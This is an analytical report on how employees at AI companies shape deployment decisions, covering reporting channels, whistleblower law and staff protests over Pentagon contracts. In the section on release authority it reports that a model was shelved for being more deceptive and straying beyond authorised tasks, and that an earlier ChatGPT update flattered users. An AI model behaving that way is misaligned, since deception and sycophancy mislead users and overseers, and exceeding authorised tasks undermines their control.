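In October 2025 Altman announced that ChatGPT would soon generate erotica for verified adults. He wanted to "treat adult users like adults" (Nolan, 2025, *Sam Altman wants to ‘treat adults like adults’*). When critics objected, he replied that OpenAI was not the "moral police of the world" (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2025, *Sam Altman says OpenAI isn’t the ‘moral police of the world’*). He had a point, since adults may lawfully read and write erotica, and many would resent a chatbot that treats them as children.

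But OpenAI could not reliably tell who was an adult. Its age checks misclassified about 12% of minors as adults, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI halts "Adult Mode" as advisors, investors, and employees raise red flags*. At that rate, some 12 million of ChatGPT's roughly 100 million weekly under-age users could have passed the checks. One member of the company's advisory board on well-being warned that OpenAI risked creating a "sexy suicide coach", and the board unanimously opposed the plan.

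Ryan Beiermeister, OpenAI's vice president of product policy, also opposed ChatGPT's "adult mode". OpenAI dismissed her in January 2026, after a leave of absence. Landymore reports in *OpenAI Fires Top Safety Exec Who Opposed ChatGPT's "Adult Mode"* that OpenAI says she discriminated against a male employee on the basis of sex, which she denies. According to TechSpot, the company says the dismissal was unrelated to any issue she had raised. The public evidence does not settle who is right. Either way, colleagues who suspect retaliation may be slower to object next time.

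Her side still won, at least for now. OpenAI delayed the launch twice, and on 25 March the Financial Times reported that it had shelved the plan indefinitely. The Next Web's *OpenAI shelves erotic ChatGPT after staff, investors, & advisors revolt* (2026) attributes the retreat to those three groups. heise online's *OpenAI also buries plans for ChatGPT adult mode* says investors' criticism and internal resistance were reportedly decisive.

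Employees probably deserve some of the credit, but it is hard to say how much. OpenAI had closed its video app, Sora, that same week and wanted to concentrate on its core products, according to Business Today (2026). It also had trouble training the new model because earlier ones had learned to avoid erotic content, according to Engadget's *OpenAI drops plans to release an adult chatbot*. Executives could have dropped the plan even if no employee had complained. But if OpenAI's own testers measured how often the age checks failed, staff also supplied one of the best technical arguments against the launch.

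The result is a long delay rather than a change in policy. A spokesperson told the Financial Times only that the plan was "on hold", and in September it still had no launch date, according to Crítica's *ChatGPT avalia liberar opção de conteúdo para adultos* (2026). If OpenAI fixes its age checks, employees who object to erotica for other reasons may have to argue the case again with fewer allies.

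### Authority before release

Safety staff have had a clearer effect on whether OpenAI releases a model at all. In September 2026 the company shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's safety chief, said the model fell short of the company's standards in alignment tests (Reuters, *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports*, September 2026). The Wall Street Journal reported that the model was more deceptive and had trouble keeping to authorised tasks.

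This case does well on the counterfactual test. OpenAI had a commercial reason to release the model and a release date, and its safety chief publicly said it stopped because of the test results. Without the tests, the company would probably have gone ahead. The case doesn't show that the testers had a veto, because executives may have been free to reject their findings. Customers also didn't wait long, since OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra in mid-November.

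Staff warnings do not always work before a release either. While OpenAI was preparing an earlier ChatGPT update, known internally as HH, the team responsible for the chatbot's tone thought HH was too eager to flatter users and keep them talking. OpenAI gave performance metrics more weight than the team's judgement, according to Khaleej Times' *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*.

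The difference may be that GPT-6.1 Astra failed tests against a company standard, while the tone team had only what the company called a "vibe check". An executive can more easily dismiss an impression than a failed test, so staff who expect to object to something have good reason to get a threshold in writing beforehand. The level of the threshold also matters, because in June 2025 a written threshold worked against the employees who wanted to call the police.

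Holding back a model is also easier than acting against a customer, because nobody depends on an unreleased model yet and holding it back doesn't require accusing anyone. But testing a model cannot replace monitoring how people use it. For example, OpenAI could not have used a model's perfect score on an alignment test to determine whether Van Rootselaar was writing fiction or planning an attack.

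### The safety teams promised to the White House

Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX have agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December 2026, according to Reuters' *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (December 2026). The deadline comes from the voluntary accord the six companies signed with President Trump in September. Minimum standards for their internal controls are due by 31 January 2027.

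Those reported commitments don't give a safety team power over how customers use a model, or even a veto over its release. A company can comply simply by having a team, regardless of what the team is allowed to stop. OpenAI already had investigators in June 2025, but they lacked the authority to call the police themselves. If the new teams gain any real power, it will more likely be over development and release, where companies already act on test results.

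The January standards could still help with commercial use if "internal controls" covers enforcement against customers. They could require a company to record every time a leader rejects a safety team's recommendation to suspend a customer or warn the police, and to show the record to its auditor. Reviewers would still not have a veto, but with such a rule in place, an auditor could have asked OpenAI in the summer of 2025 why it was not reporting Van Rootselaar, while there was still time to reconsider.

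## Objecting inside the company: review bodies, reporting channels and legal protection

An employee who objects to a customer's use of a model usually starts with a manager. If the manager does nothing, the employee can go to the people who review contracts or ethics, then to an anonymous reporting line, the board and finally a regulator. An early objection can reach executives while they are still negotiating a contract. The later steps exist mostly to catch wrongdoing, which is a problem for staff because many of the uses they opposed in 2026 were lawful.

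Managers may also put schedules ahead of employees' concerns. *September 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) cites a New York Times report that OpenAI executives dismissed employees' warnings about weak oversight of model testing to keep releases on schedule. Those warnings were about testing, but a manager has at least as much reason to hesitate before acting on a complaint about a paying customer.

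### What the companies' reporting channels cover

| Company | Channel | Does it cover a customer's use? |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Compliance team and anonymous Integrity Line | Yes, as "misuse potential" |
| Anthropic | Emergency system, general forum and anonymous line | Yes for the emergency system; the anonymous line is for breaches of the company's own safety commitments |
| Google | DeepMind's reporting policy unpublished as of January 2026; ethics review of some projects | Unknown for the reporting line; the review has covered at least one military bid |
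| Microsoft | "Trusted Technology Review", anonymous if the employee wishes | Probably, if the use may violate company policy |

OpenAI's *Raising Concerns Policy* (2026) separates misconduct (breaking the law or company policy) from "AI Safety Concerns", which are good-faith worries that a product could harm customers, third parties or society. If an employee reports misconduct, OpenAI aims to acknowledge the report within two business days, assign an investigator and give an update within 30 days. If the employee raises a safety concern instead, the Compliance team checks whether the right people are making the decision and have enough information. The team can pass the concern to senior leaders or the board's safety committee, or close it as "a business or policy decision" that the appropriate people have made. OpenAI says this process is not a formal investigation.

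If this policy had applied in June 2025, an investigator who wanted to warn the police about Jesse Van Rootselaar could have received that answer, because senior people had considered her account and made a decision. Employees who think a customer has broken OpenAI's usage rules should therefore report it as misconduct. The policy counts intentional violations of AI policies as misconduct and covers third parties "such as suppliers or partners", although it does not mention customers.

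The AI Whistleblower Initiative (AIWI), a nonprofit that campaigns for companies to publish their policies for raising concerns, considers OpenAI's the most comprehensive of any frontier AI company. But AIWI's *OpenAI Expands Their Raising Concerns Policy* (2026) notes that the policy describes no appeal process and no direct route to the board's safety committee for someone who disagrees with the result.

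Anthropic's *Voluntary Commitments* describes an emergency system for incidents involving potentially harmful uses of its services, which clearly covers customers' conduct. The anonymous line is specifically for violations of the Responsible Scaling Policy, which sets out how the company handles severe risks from its models. An engineer therefore has no obvious channel for reporting a customer's surveillance programme anonymously, unless one of Anthropic's unpublished policies provides one. AIWI notes that such policies exist for other kinds of misconduct. Members of Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust elect some of the company's directors, but this is a slow way to stop a particular customer.

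Microsoft created its reporting channel in response to a Guardian report that Israeli military intelligence was storing intercepted Palestinian phone calls on the company's cloud. Microsoft found evidence for parts of the report and cut off some services. In November 2025 its president, Brad Smith, told staff in a memo published by GeekWire that they could now report practices that may violate company policies on "the development and deployment of our technology". Given why the channel was created, "deployment" presumably includes how customers use the technology. An employee still has to point to a policy that the use may violate, and the reporting form offers no obvious way to argue that the policy itself is too weak. Smith also promised to strengthen the human-rights review that Microsoft carries out before signing some contracts. That could matter more than the form, because reviewers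 can act before anyone depends on the service.

### Google's withdrawal from a drone-swarm contest

Early in 2026 Google entered a $100 million Pentagon contest to build technology that would turn a commander's spoken orders into instructions for a swarm of autonomous drones. Bloomberg's *Google Drops Out of Pentagon Drone Swarm Contest After Advancing* (2026) reports that Google's proposal was among the successful ones, but the company told the government on 11 February, a few weeks after submitting it, that it was withdrawing. Google officially cited a lack of "resourcing", but records reviewed by Bloomberg show that the decision followed an internal ethics review.

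That explanation is possible but not very convincing, because a company short of engineers would more likely notice the shortage before submitting a proposal than a few weeks later. Google probably withdrew because of the ethics review. *Google Drops Out of Pentagon Drone Swarm Contest*, UAS Vision's longer text of the Bloomberg article, adds that several employees on the project were disappointed, so at least part of the team wanted to continue. A spokesperson said Google wanted to focus on work where its models are most effective, and did not address questions about the ethics review.

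It is less clear that ordinary staff influenced Google's withdrawal from the bid. Bloomberg's account does not identify the reviewers, who may have been executives. A mass protest is unlikely to have been the cause, since Google withdrew more than two months before hundreds of employees signed the April letter against classified work, and few of them may have known about the bid. Google's leaders may have remembered Project Maven and withdrawn because they expected staff to object, which would still be a form of employee influence, but nobody has produced evidence of this.

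OpenAI, Palantir and xAI continued in the contest without Google. Its later stages required "target-related awareness and sharing" and "launch to termination". Bloomberg's *Anthropic Made Pitch in Drone Swarm Contest During Pentagon Feud* (2026) reported that Anthropic had also applied, but the Pentagon did not select it. Anthropic had decided that its proposal did not cross its red line on autonomous weapons and would help with developing and testing the technology. Google and Anthropic had both expressed reservations about autonomous weapons but reached opposite conclusions about the contest, showing that the strictness of a review depends on the standard reviewers apply.

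### Why an all-lawful-use deal gives reviewers less to examine

Google's reviewers could find out what the drone contest was for because the organisers had described the product, its users and the later stages. The all-lawful-use clause that Google accepted less than three months later doesn't specify a use, so a reviewer has to judge every lawful use the Pentagon might make, from translating manuals to choosing targets, and guess how common each will be.

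The Next Web points out that Google cannot see what happens on classified networks, so its reviewers will not get a second chance once the Pentagon starts using the model. If officers used Gemini to help build the same voice control for drones, Google's reviewers might never see a proposal.

Google told Bloomberg that giving the Pentagon access to its existing models stops short of developing custom ones. This distinction has some merit, because Google's engineers would have had to build the drone software themselves. But it becomes less useful as general-purpose models improve, because the customer needs less custom work from the supplier to get the same result.

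The government has taken on more responsibility for checking how AI is used while loosening its own checks. *Governance as a “Blocker”*, a commentary on Hegseth's January memorandum, argues that "any lawful use" language shifts risk management to the government. The memorandum treats testing and contracting procedures as obstacles and lets a new Barrier Removal Board waive them.

### Alex Turner's proposed review body

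Alex Turner, who campaigned against Google's deal and later resigned, designed a review process to restore limits to government contracts. Turner's *A Red Line and Oversight Framework for Government AI Contracts* (2026) begins with two standards. The first requires a person to exercise judgement over each decision to use force, except in systems that shoot down incoming weapons. The second bars governments from using bulk data to profile people unless they already have specific grounds to investigate each person. This standard explicitly covers purchased data, so the defence analyst could not rank 4,000 residents of Ohio without a judge's approval for each one.

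A customer that insists on an all-lawful-use clause would have to show the company's cleared reviewers the legal analysis behind its intended uses. The company would supply only task-specific models to networks it cannot monitor. These terms would give reviewers material to examine before and after the contract is signed.

Seven senior people would sit on the body. At least four would come from AI research, two from teams that work on government contracts, and one from outside AI, such as a specialist in the law of war. They would review risky contracts before the company signed them. The detailed rules allow ten business days for review and an extension of ten more, and this period starts only when the reviewers confirm that they have all the documents. A contract could therefore wait four weeks or longer, although Turner describes delays as capped at ten days. If the reviewers issued no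 finding or written hold in time, the contract could go ahead.

The body could not block a contract. If it found that a contract broke a standard, the chief scientist or chief executive could still sign it after explaining why in writing. Once a year, everyone working on the company's AI would learn how many findings leaders had overruled, but not what the findings were. An engineer could also ask about the status of an assigned project and get an answer within ten business days. If leaders had overruled a finding on that project, the company could not require the engineer to keep working on it. This right to stop may be the most valuable part of the design for an individual employee, because it does not depend on persuading the chief executive.

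The reviewers would have real authority only over the tools for monitoring and suspending a customer, which the company could not remove or weaken without their approval. Turner's case to executives is partly about legal risk. In *Al Shimari v. CACI*, an appeals court upheld a $42 million verdict against a contractor over abuse at Abu Ghraib prison. A documented review might help a company defend itself in a similar case, though, as Turner acknowledges, no court has yet held an AI supplier liable on a comparable theory.

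#### Would it survive pressure?

Review bodies and boards can back down when the stakes are high. Tech Policy Press' *Anthropic’s Red Lines Are No Substitute for Public Law* warns that a new chief executive or board could quietly revise even Anthropic's limits, and that the company has already weakened its Responsible Scaling Policy. It also argues that directors' duties to shareholders will weigh against keeping costly red lines once Anthropic goes public. That point is overstated, because American courts give directors wide latitude to turn down business for the company's long-term good. The risk of quiet revision is harder to dismiss, since Google deleted its pledges on weapons and surveillance.

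Turner assumes that leaders may give way and tries to make it visible when they do. Leaders could abolish the body, but only after giving AI staff 30 days' notice and disclosing any unresolved findings.

Suppose Google had adopted the framework in March 2026. Five reviewers find that the Gemini deal breaks both standards, and Sundar Pichai, Google's chief executive, signs it anyway. Engineers assigned to the deal can learn within two weeks that he overruled the reviewers, and can ask for other work, but the Pentagon still gets the model. The framework would have changed the contract only if the prospect of disclosure had made Pichai bargain harder, and even then the Pentagon might have refused, since it had just rejected two red lines from Anthropic.

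The appointment process is a bigger weakness than the lack of a veto. The chief scientist would choose the members and could remove any of them by giving a written explanation. A chief scientist who wanted to avoid embarrassment could appoint people who rarely object. The annual report would then show no overruled findings, just as it would if the company's contracts were all unobjectionable. Staggered terms and the four research seats would slow the change in membership but not prevent it.

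### What American law protects

Most American employees work at will, meaning that an employer can dismiss them for any reason the law does not forbid. A company's promise not to retaliate may not protect them. AIWI warns that internal policies create enforceable rights only if they are explicitly written to do so and the employment contract does not disclaim those rights.

AIWI also cites research finding that people who reported internally account for more than 90% of corporate retaliation cases under federal whistleblower laws. Using the approved channel therefore does not guarantee safety, though the figure does not show that internal reporting is more dangerous than going to a regulator, because most whistleblowers may start inside the company. AIWI's advice to consult an independent lawyer before reporting anything serious is sound, particularly because the company's lawyers represent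 the company.

#### Protests about what a product is used for

The National Labor Relations Act protects employees who act together for "mutual aid or protection", whether or not they have a union. It does not cover supervisors. In *Eastex v. NLRB* (1978), the Supreme Court held that this protection extends to some political causes that affect people as workers, but that a cause's link to workers' interests can be too weak to qualify. A campaign against the use of a company's models to surveil the public may not be protected, because it has little connection to the employees' own pay or conditions.

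Employees can also lose legal protection if they publicly criticise their company's product. In 1953 the Supreme Court upheld the dismissal of technicians at a North Carolina television station who, during a labour dispute, had handed out leaflets attacking the station's programmes without mentioning the dispute. An engineer is therefore more likely to be protected when making a demand about work, such as a right to refuse military assignments without punishment, than when demanding that the company drop a customer. A petition can make both demands, but the first does not necessarily protect the second.

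The method of protest also matters. In April 2024, Google employees opposed to Project Nimbus, the Israeli cloud contract, held sit-ins at offices in New York and California, and police arrested nine people. Google dismissed 28 employees the next day, and organisers later put the total at about 50. Google said everyone it dismissed had taken part in disruptive activity, but some of them denied this.

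Dismissed workers complained to the National Labor Relations Board that Google had punished them for a peaceful protest connected to their working conditions. The connection was arguably there, since some of them did not want their own labour to support the Israeli military. But the Supreme Court ruled in 1939 that employees who occupy an employer's property can lose the law's protection, so those who only watched or handed out leaflets had a stronger case than those who refused to leave. The outcome of the complaints is unclear, and they are not a reliable precedent for employers or staff.

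#### California's SB 53

Ordinary whistleblower laws mostly protect people who report lawbreaking. Thirteen current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind complained about this limit in a 2024 open letter, because the risks they feared were not yet illegal. *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026) describes the letter and argues for a whistleblower law specific to AI. Koch leads AIWI, which supports whistleblowers, so the article comes from an advocate, but it describes the gap in legal protection accurately.

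California partly filled that gap with SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, which took effect in January 2026. It protects employees whose job includes assessing or managing the risk of critical safety incidents. They can report a violation of the act, or a specific and substantial danger from a "catastrophic risk", to the state's attorney general, federal authorities or a responsible person inside the company.

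Under SB 53, a catastrophic risk must involve more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. It must also take one of a few forms, such as expert help with a biological weapon. The definition excludes the lawful activity of the federal government, so the law offers little protection to someone who objects to the Pentagon's lawful use of a model, even if that use endangers many people.

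The act does improve reporting channels. Large developers must provide an anonymous channel, send monthly updates to the person who reported a concern, and report to officers and directors every quarter. AIWI found that OpenAI's policy did not explicitly commit to the monthly updates or quarterly reports, though the company may provide them in practice.

#### The federal AI Whistleblower Protection Act

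Chuck Grassley, the Republican chairman of the Senate Judiciary Committee, introduced the AI Whistleblower Protection Act in May 2025 with bipartisan support. It would cover current and former employees and contractors. According to The Legal 500's *Congress Weighs Federal AI Whistleblower Protections For Tech Industry Insiders* (2026), the bill would protect them when they report violations of federal law, security vulnerabilities, or a company's failure to respond properly to a specific danger that AI poses to public safety. The last category matters most here because a company can fail to respond to a danger without breaking any existing law.

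Grassley tried to fast-track the bill in late September, but it was still pending in November. If Congress does not pass it before the current term ends in early January 2027, a sponsor will have to reintroduce it in the next Congress. Democrats will control both chambers of that Congress, with 56 seats in the Senate, according to Lau and colleagues' *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*. The bill's bipartisan support should help it pass, but as of December 2026 it does not yet protect employees.

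### European and British rules

The EU's whistleblower directive protects people who report breaches of EU law in listed areas, and the AI Act extends this protection to people who report breaches of that act. But the AI Act does not apply to systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes, so the directive is more useful to an employee worried about how a bank or an employer uses a model than to one worried about how an army does. The appendix to OpenAI's policy explains that EU law may protect someone who goes to the press if, for example, they have already reported the problem and appropriate action was not taken in time, or they reasonably believe that there is an imminent danger to the public interest.

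British law protects more reports about lawful conduct. The Public Interest Disclosure Act 1998 covers a worker who reports a danger to anyone's health or safety, even if nobody has broken the law and the danger is abroad, as long as the worker reasonably believes that the report is in the public interest. A researcher at Google DeepMind in London who thinks Gemini will misidentify people as military targets may therefore be protected in reporting this to Google. A colleague who objects to surveillance only because it invades privacy would need to identify a legal duty that somebody is breaching.

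### Classified work

None of these laws lets an employee give classified information to a journalist. Doing so can be a crime in the United States even if the employee wants to expose something harmful. British law does not protect whistleblowers whose disclosure is itself an offence, for example under the Official Secrets Acts.

An American engineer with a security clearance can take a complaint to the Pentagon's inspector general or, through set procedures, to the intelligence committees in Congress. These officials can read the evidence, but their job is mainly to look for illegality, waste and abuse. They may have nothing to investigate if the engineer objects that a lawful operation is wrong.

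A separate statute protects employees of defence contractors who report violations of law, abuses of authority connected to a Pentagon contract, or "a substantial and specific danger to public health or safety". They can report to the inspector general, to Congress or to the person who handles misconduct at their company. The statute largely excludes work for intelligence agencies, and it may not cover the flexible agreements that the Pentagon often uses to buy new technology outside ordinary procurement rules.

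### An engineer who reports a lawful use

Suppose an engineer in San Francisco, who supervises nobody, learns from an unclassified support request that the defence analyst is using the company's model to rank 4,000 Ohio residents based on purchased location data. The agency's lawyers consider the ranking lawful. The engineer reports it to the Compliance team and loses the job a month later.

| Law | Does it protect the engineer? |
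|---|---|
| National Labor Relations Act | Probably not, since the engineer acted alone and the report was not about working conditions |
| California's general whistleblower law | Only if the engineer reasonably believed that somebody was breaking the law, even if mistaken |
| SB 53 | No, unless the report also disclosed a violation of the act |
| Defence contractor statute | Possibly, as an abuse of authority, but probably not if the analyst works for an intelligence agency |
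| AI Whistleblower Protection Act | No, because Congress has not passed it |

The engineer is therefore most likely to be protected if the report states a reasonable legal theory. Under California's general law, it is not enough to write "This is wrong." A report that says "I believe this search violates the Fourth Amendment" might be protected if the engineer has grounds for believing it, because the law does not require the employee to be right. A lawyer could help the engineer find a legal theory before sending anything.

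The result changes if the same engineer reports that the model keeps mistaking civilians' cars for military vehicles and that officers are using its answers to choose targets. That is a specific danger to people's safety, so the defence contractor statute fits much better, as would Grassley's bill if Congress passed it. SB 53 probably still wouldn't apply to a lawful federal operation. American law gives an engineer more protection for reporting that a model is unreliable than for reporting that it works well for a purpose the engineer considers wrong.

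## Letters, petitions and unions

An engineer acting alone who reports a lawful use of a model has little legal protection and may be told that senior people have already decided. In 2025 and 2026 many employees acted together, mostly in public. They signed open letters, backed a lawsuit, occupied offices and tried to organise a union. The table grades the main attempts on the scale used for the 2018 protest against Project Maven.

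| Attempt | Main demand | Known support | Grade |
|---|---|---|---|
| "We Will Not Be Divided", February 2026 | Google and OpenAI should refuse the Pentagon's terms | 96 OpenAI staff before its deal; almost 1,000 signers later, across both companies | No visible effect on OpenAI's decision to sign |
| Criticism of OpenAI's deal, February and March 2026 | Firmer limits on use | Several named researchers and many unnamed colleagues | Changed wording, with help from customers and the press |
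| Letter to the Pentagon and Congress, February 2026 | Withdraw Anthropic's designation | Staff of many firms, including OpenAI vice presidents | No visible effect |
| Court brief, March 2026 | Rule for Anthropic | 37 staff of Google and OpenAI | No visible effect on the ruling; possibly a delay to Google's deal |
| Letter to Google's chief executive, April 2026 | Refuse all classified work | More than 560 at first, about 1,000 by May | No visible effect |
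| Campaign at Microsoft, 2024 and 2025 | Stop supplying the Israeli military | An organised group of current and former staff | Changed outcome for one customer, mainly because of the press |

### OpenAI's deal and its amendment

#### "We Will Not Be Divided"

On 26 February 2026, the day before Anthropic's deadline to accept the Pentagon's terms, employees of Google and OpenAI published a joint open letter. They asked their leaders to keep refusing permission to use the companies' models for domestic mass surveillance and for "autonomously killing people without human oversight", as quoted in The Decoder's *Google Deepmind and OpenAI employees demand Anthropic-style red lines*.

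According to Axios' *Google, OpenAI workers push for military AI limits* (2026), the signers wrote that the Pentagon was trying to divide the companies "with fear that the other will give in", a strategy they said works only if nobody knows where the others stand. Google gains little by refusing if OpenAI will accept the next day, so each company's best choice depends on what it expects the other to do. But Google's leaders needed to know what Altman would do, and the letter could only show where employees stood.

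The organisers verified signatures and let people withhold their names. Engadget's *Google and OpenAI employees sign open letter in ‘solidarity’ with Anthropic* reported more than 450 signers early on, nearly 400 of them from Google. OpenAI, which has several thousand employees and was about to sign a deal with the Pentagon, had far fewer signers. Gizmodo's *OpenAI Leadership Defends Deal With Pentagon as Employees Wait in Limbo* reported that 96 had signed before the company announced the deal. Nolan's (2026) *Google and OpenAI employees back Anthropic in a legal fight* put the total at close to 900 by 10 March, and TechRadar's *Hundreds of Google and OpenAI employees sign open letter* later put it at almost 1,000.

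The letter probably came too late for OpenAI. The Decoder's *After leaks and massive criticism, OpenAI adds safeguard clauses to Pentagon contract* cites a New York Times report that Altman contacted Emil Michael one day after the Pentagon gave Anthropic its ultimatum, and that they had a framework within 24 hours. That would mean OpenAI accepted "all lawful use" on about the day the letter appeared. According to Fortune (2026), Altman told employees on 27 February that the government was willing to put OpenAI's red lines in the contract. The letter may have made him keener to get them, but Anthropic's public dispute had already made the first two red lines the obvious limits to ask for.

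Jonathan Iwry, a fellow at the Wharton School's Accountable AI Lab, told Nolan that the other AI companies "could have closed ranks and stood together against the Pentagon". Their lawyers might have advised against it because of antitrust law. In 1990 the Supreme Court held that a group of private lawyers had broken that law by jointly refusing to represent poor defendants until the District of Columbia paid them more. A court might well treat an agreement to refuse mass surveillance differently, since it would not be about price. Still, executives had good reason to avoid the risk while the administration was threatening Anthropic. Each company could have announced its own limits without coordinating with the others.

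#### What caused the amendment

OpenAI announced its deal late on 27 February, and some of its researchers publicly criticised it over the following days. Kahn reports that Leo Gao, who works on alignment, accused the company of "window dressing" a contract that allowed use for all lawful purposes. Aidan McLaughlin, a research scientist, wrote that he didn't think the deal "was worth it", in a post that drew nearly 500,000 views. On 2 March OpenAI announced an amendment that bars intentional domestic surveillance, including with purchased data.

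Customers had also reacted quickly. *ChatGPT Uninstalls Surge Amidst Deal With US Department of War* (Lee, 2026) reports that Americans uninstalled the ChatGPT app almost four times as often on 28 February as the day before, though Lee doesn't give the number of uninstalls. One-star reviews rose by 775% the same day, and on 2 March Claude had more American downloads than ChatGPT for the first time. But ChatGPT's daily American users were down only 2% on the previous week, and its mobile audience was still about 60 times Claude's. The boycott was embarrassing for OpenAI and might have grown, but the company had lost few users by then.

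Outside critics had pointed out that the first version of the contract might not cover purchased location data. Katrina Mulligan, who runs OpenAI's national security partnerships, replied in a public Q&A that weekend that the company "can't protect against a government agency buying commercially available datasets". She added that the contract already prohibited mass domestic surveillance. By Monday OpenAI had negotiated a clause against using such data to track Americans. The law had not changed over the weekend and, by OpenAI's account, the Pentagon had never intended to use its tools for domestic surveillance. Public and internal pressure is therefore the most likely reason OpenAI went back to the Pentagon.

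Some evidence suggests that pressure from employees in particular contributed to the amendment. Altman first explained the amendment in an internal post, which he later shared on X, according to Axios. The Information reports that he, Mulligan and Boaz Barak, who works on AI safety, tried to calm employees by explaining the deal in more detail. Employees could also tell Altman which clauses to fix, which customers could not do by deleting an app. Noam Brown, a prominent OpenAI researcher, wrote that the original wording left open questions about new kinds of surveillance that AI makes possible, and that the update addressed them.

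But Altman could have learned about the gap from outside lawyers rather than employees. He attributed the change to "so much focus" on civil liberties, which could refer to any of his critics. According to The Decoder, the likely cause was a series of leaks showing how actively OpenAI had pursued the deal while Anthropic was still negotiating. Some of those leaks may have come from employees.

Google is a rough comparison. In April, hundreds of its employees protested against a deal with weaker terms, but Google faced no comparable consumer boycott and, as Nolan notes, much less outside scrutiny. It did not publicly change anything. This suggests that OpenAI's employees would have achieved less without pressure from customers and the press. OpenAI also had more bargaining power, because the Pentagon had just banned the supplier of the only AI model it had authorised for classified work. Altman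 asked Michael to rework the contract, and Michael had good reason to agree. A Pentagon official told Axios that the new language showed the dispute "was never about 'mass surveillance' in the first place", so officials may have thought they were giving up very little.

Staff pressure probably contributed to the amendment, but it may not have been enough on its own. Employees also got only part of what they wanted, as the new wording does not mention autonomous weapons, one of the two subjects of the February letter. Gold reports in *Some OpenAI staff are fuming about its Pentagon deal* that Jasmine Wang, who works on safety at OpenAI, asked for "independent legal counsel" to analyse the new language. Other employees wanted independent lawyers to read the full contract and share their analysis with concerned staff.

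Employees at other companies could usefully make the same request. A lawyer with a security clearance could read a classified contract without anyone publishing it, and the customer would not have to give up any use of the model. Executives who are confident in their contract would find it awkward to refuse.

### Support for Anthropic from its rivals' staff

Employees also tried to influence the government directly. After Hegseth announced on 27 February that he would designate Anthropic a supply-chain risk, technology workers asked the Pentagon to withdraw the designation and Congress to examine it. They warned in *An open letter to the Department of War and Congress* that the government was telling every technology company to "accept whatever terms the government demands, or face retaliation". According to MeriTalk, the signers included employees of OpenAI, Slack and IBM. Hegseth still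 formally signed the designation on 3 March.

OpenAI vice presidents and department heads signed this letter, according to Gizmodo. They risked less than a researcher who told the company to turn down a contract, because Altman had also publicly opposed the designation. The seniority of a letter's signers is therefore a poor measure of the pressure on their employer, unless they are asking for something the employer does not want.

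#### The court brief

On 9 March, hours after Anthropic sued, 37 engineers, researchers and other professionals at Google and OpenAI filed an amicus brief in its support, by the count in Gizmodo's *Google and OpenAI Just Filed a Legal Brief in Support of Anthropic*. An amicus brief lets people who aren't parties to a case put arguments to the court. The most senior signer was Jeff Dean, Google's chief scientist. The signers, who acted in a personal capacity, argued that punishing Anthropic would harm American competitiveness in AI, according to Nolan.

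Judge Lin suspended the government's measures 17 days later, but there is little reason to think the brief influenced her. She based her rulings on legal issues that Anthropic's own lawyers had raised, none of which depends on what engineers at rival companies think about competitiveness.

The brief may have had more effect on Google's own negotiations. Alex Turner, the DeepMind researcher who designed a review body for government contracts, persuaded Dean to sign it. In *Why I left Google DeepMind*, Turner writes that he may have made the Pentagon more hesitant about a deal with Google. He does not attribute this to the brief alone, but it is a plausible cause, because Pentagon officials almost certainly knew that the chief scientist of a prospective supplier was backing Anthropic against them in court.

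Google signed the Pentagon contract seven weeks after the brief. If the Pentagon's hesitation accounts for any of that time, the grade is "delay", though the evidence is an organiser's cautious assessment of his own campaign. Warier officials might not have helped the objectors either. An official who worries that Google's staff might interfere has a reason to insist that Google cannot veto operations, and the contract includes that clause. But the Pentagon had wanted broad terms from every supplier since January, so it may have asked for the clause anyway.

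### Google's April letter

On Monday 27 April, more than 560 Google employees sent a letter to Sundar Pichai, the chief executive, asking him to refuse all classified work. Google signed its Pentagon deal that afternoon.

DeepMind staff coordinated the letter, according to The Irish Times. About two-fifths of the signers worked in Google's AI division and a similar share in its cloud division, so many came from the divisions that would build and sell the service. Roughly two-thirds of the signers gave their names, and more than 18 were principals, directors or vice presidents. TAG24's *Pentagon reaches deal to expand use of Google AI after Anthropic dispute* put the number of signers above 600, and it reached about 1,000 by early May. Eastern Eye's *Google is the third tech giant to sign a Pentagon deal* gives a figure of 950, but probably for the February letter, since it describes one urging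 Google to follow Anthropic's example.

The employees asked for much more than Anthropic's two red lines. One organiser's reason was that "classified workloads are by definition opaque". This is a good argument, but improving a clause would not have satisfied the signers. Pichai would have had to give up the deal, two months after the government had blacklisted Anthropic for refusing similar terms.

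Turner had also made a more modest proposal, sending Demis Hassabis 25 pages of contract language and oversight mechanisms that Google could have offered the Pentagon as a compromise. Hassabis passed them to senior policy staff, but by Turner's account nothing came of them before Google signed the contract.

The letter very probably had no chance of stopping the deal. The two sides must have settled most of the text before that Monday, so Pichai would have had to abandon a nearly finished agreement within hours. Google's leaders also knew about the opposition, because DeepMind employees had objected in internal discussions and petitioned Dean in February. The new letter showed that the opposition had spread, but the executives had already decided to negotiate despite it.

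An earlier letter might have had a better chance, particularly in early March, when OpenAI was renegotiating and the Pentagon had few suppliers. Employees who want to try again over Gemini need a contract renewal date to campaign around, as the Maven organisers had.

Secrecy makes it difficult for employees to influence contracts, because they can't influence one they learn about on the day Google signs it. A DeepMind researcher told Nolan that staff should use "the little leverage that exists" to get leaders to commit to more transparency. That is a sensible next demand, although it would not restrict how the Pentagon uses the models.

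### Microsoft and the Israeli military

Microsoft cut off a military customer in 2025. The case is mostly about cloud storage rather than frontier models, but it is a rare example of a large supplier stopping a government's use of its products after deployment.

In 2024, Microsoft employees formed No Azure for Apartheid to campaign against the sale of the company's Azure cloud service to the Israeli military. In October 2024, Hossam Nasr, one of the group's founders, organised a vigil on Microsoft's campus for Palestinians killed in Gaza. He says Microsoft dismissed him by phone the next day, according to In These Times' *AI's Rise is Being Fueled by the Sprawling U.S. Military State*. In May 2025, Microsoft said it had found no evidence that its technology had been used to harm people in Gaza.

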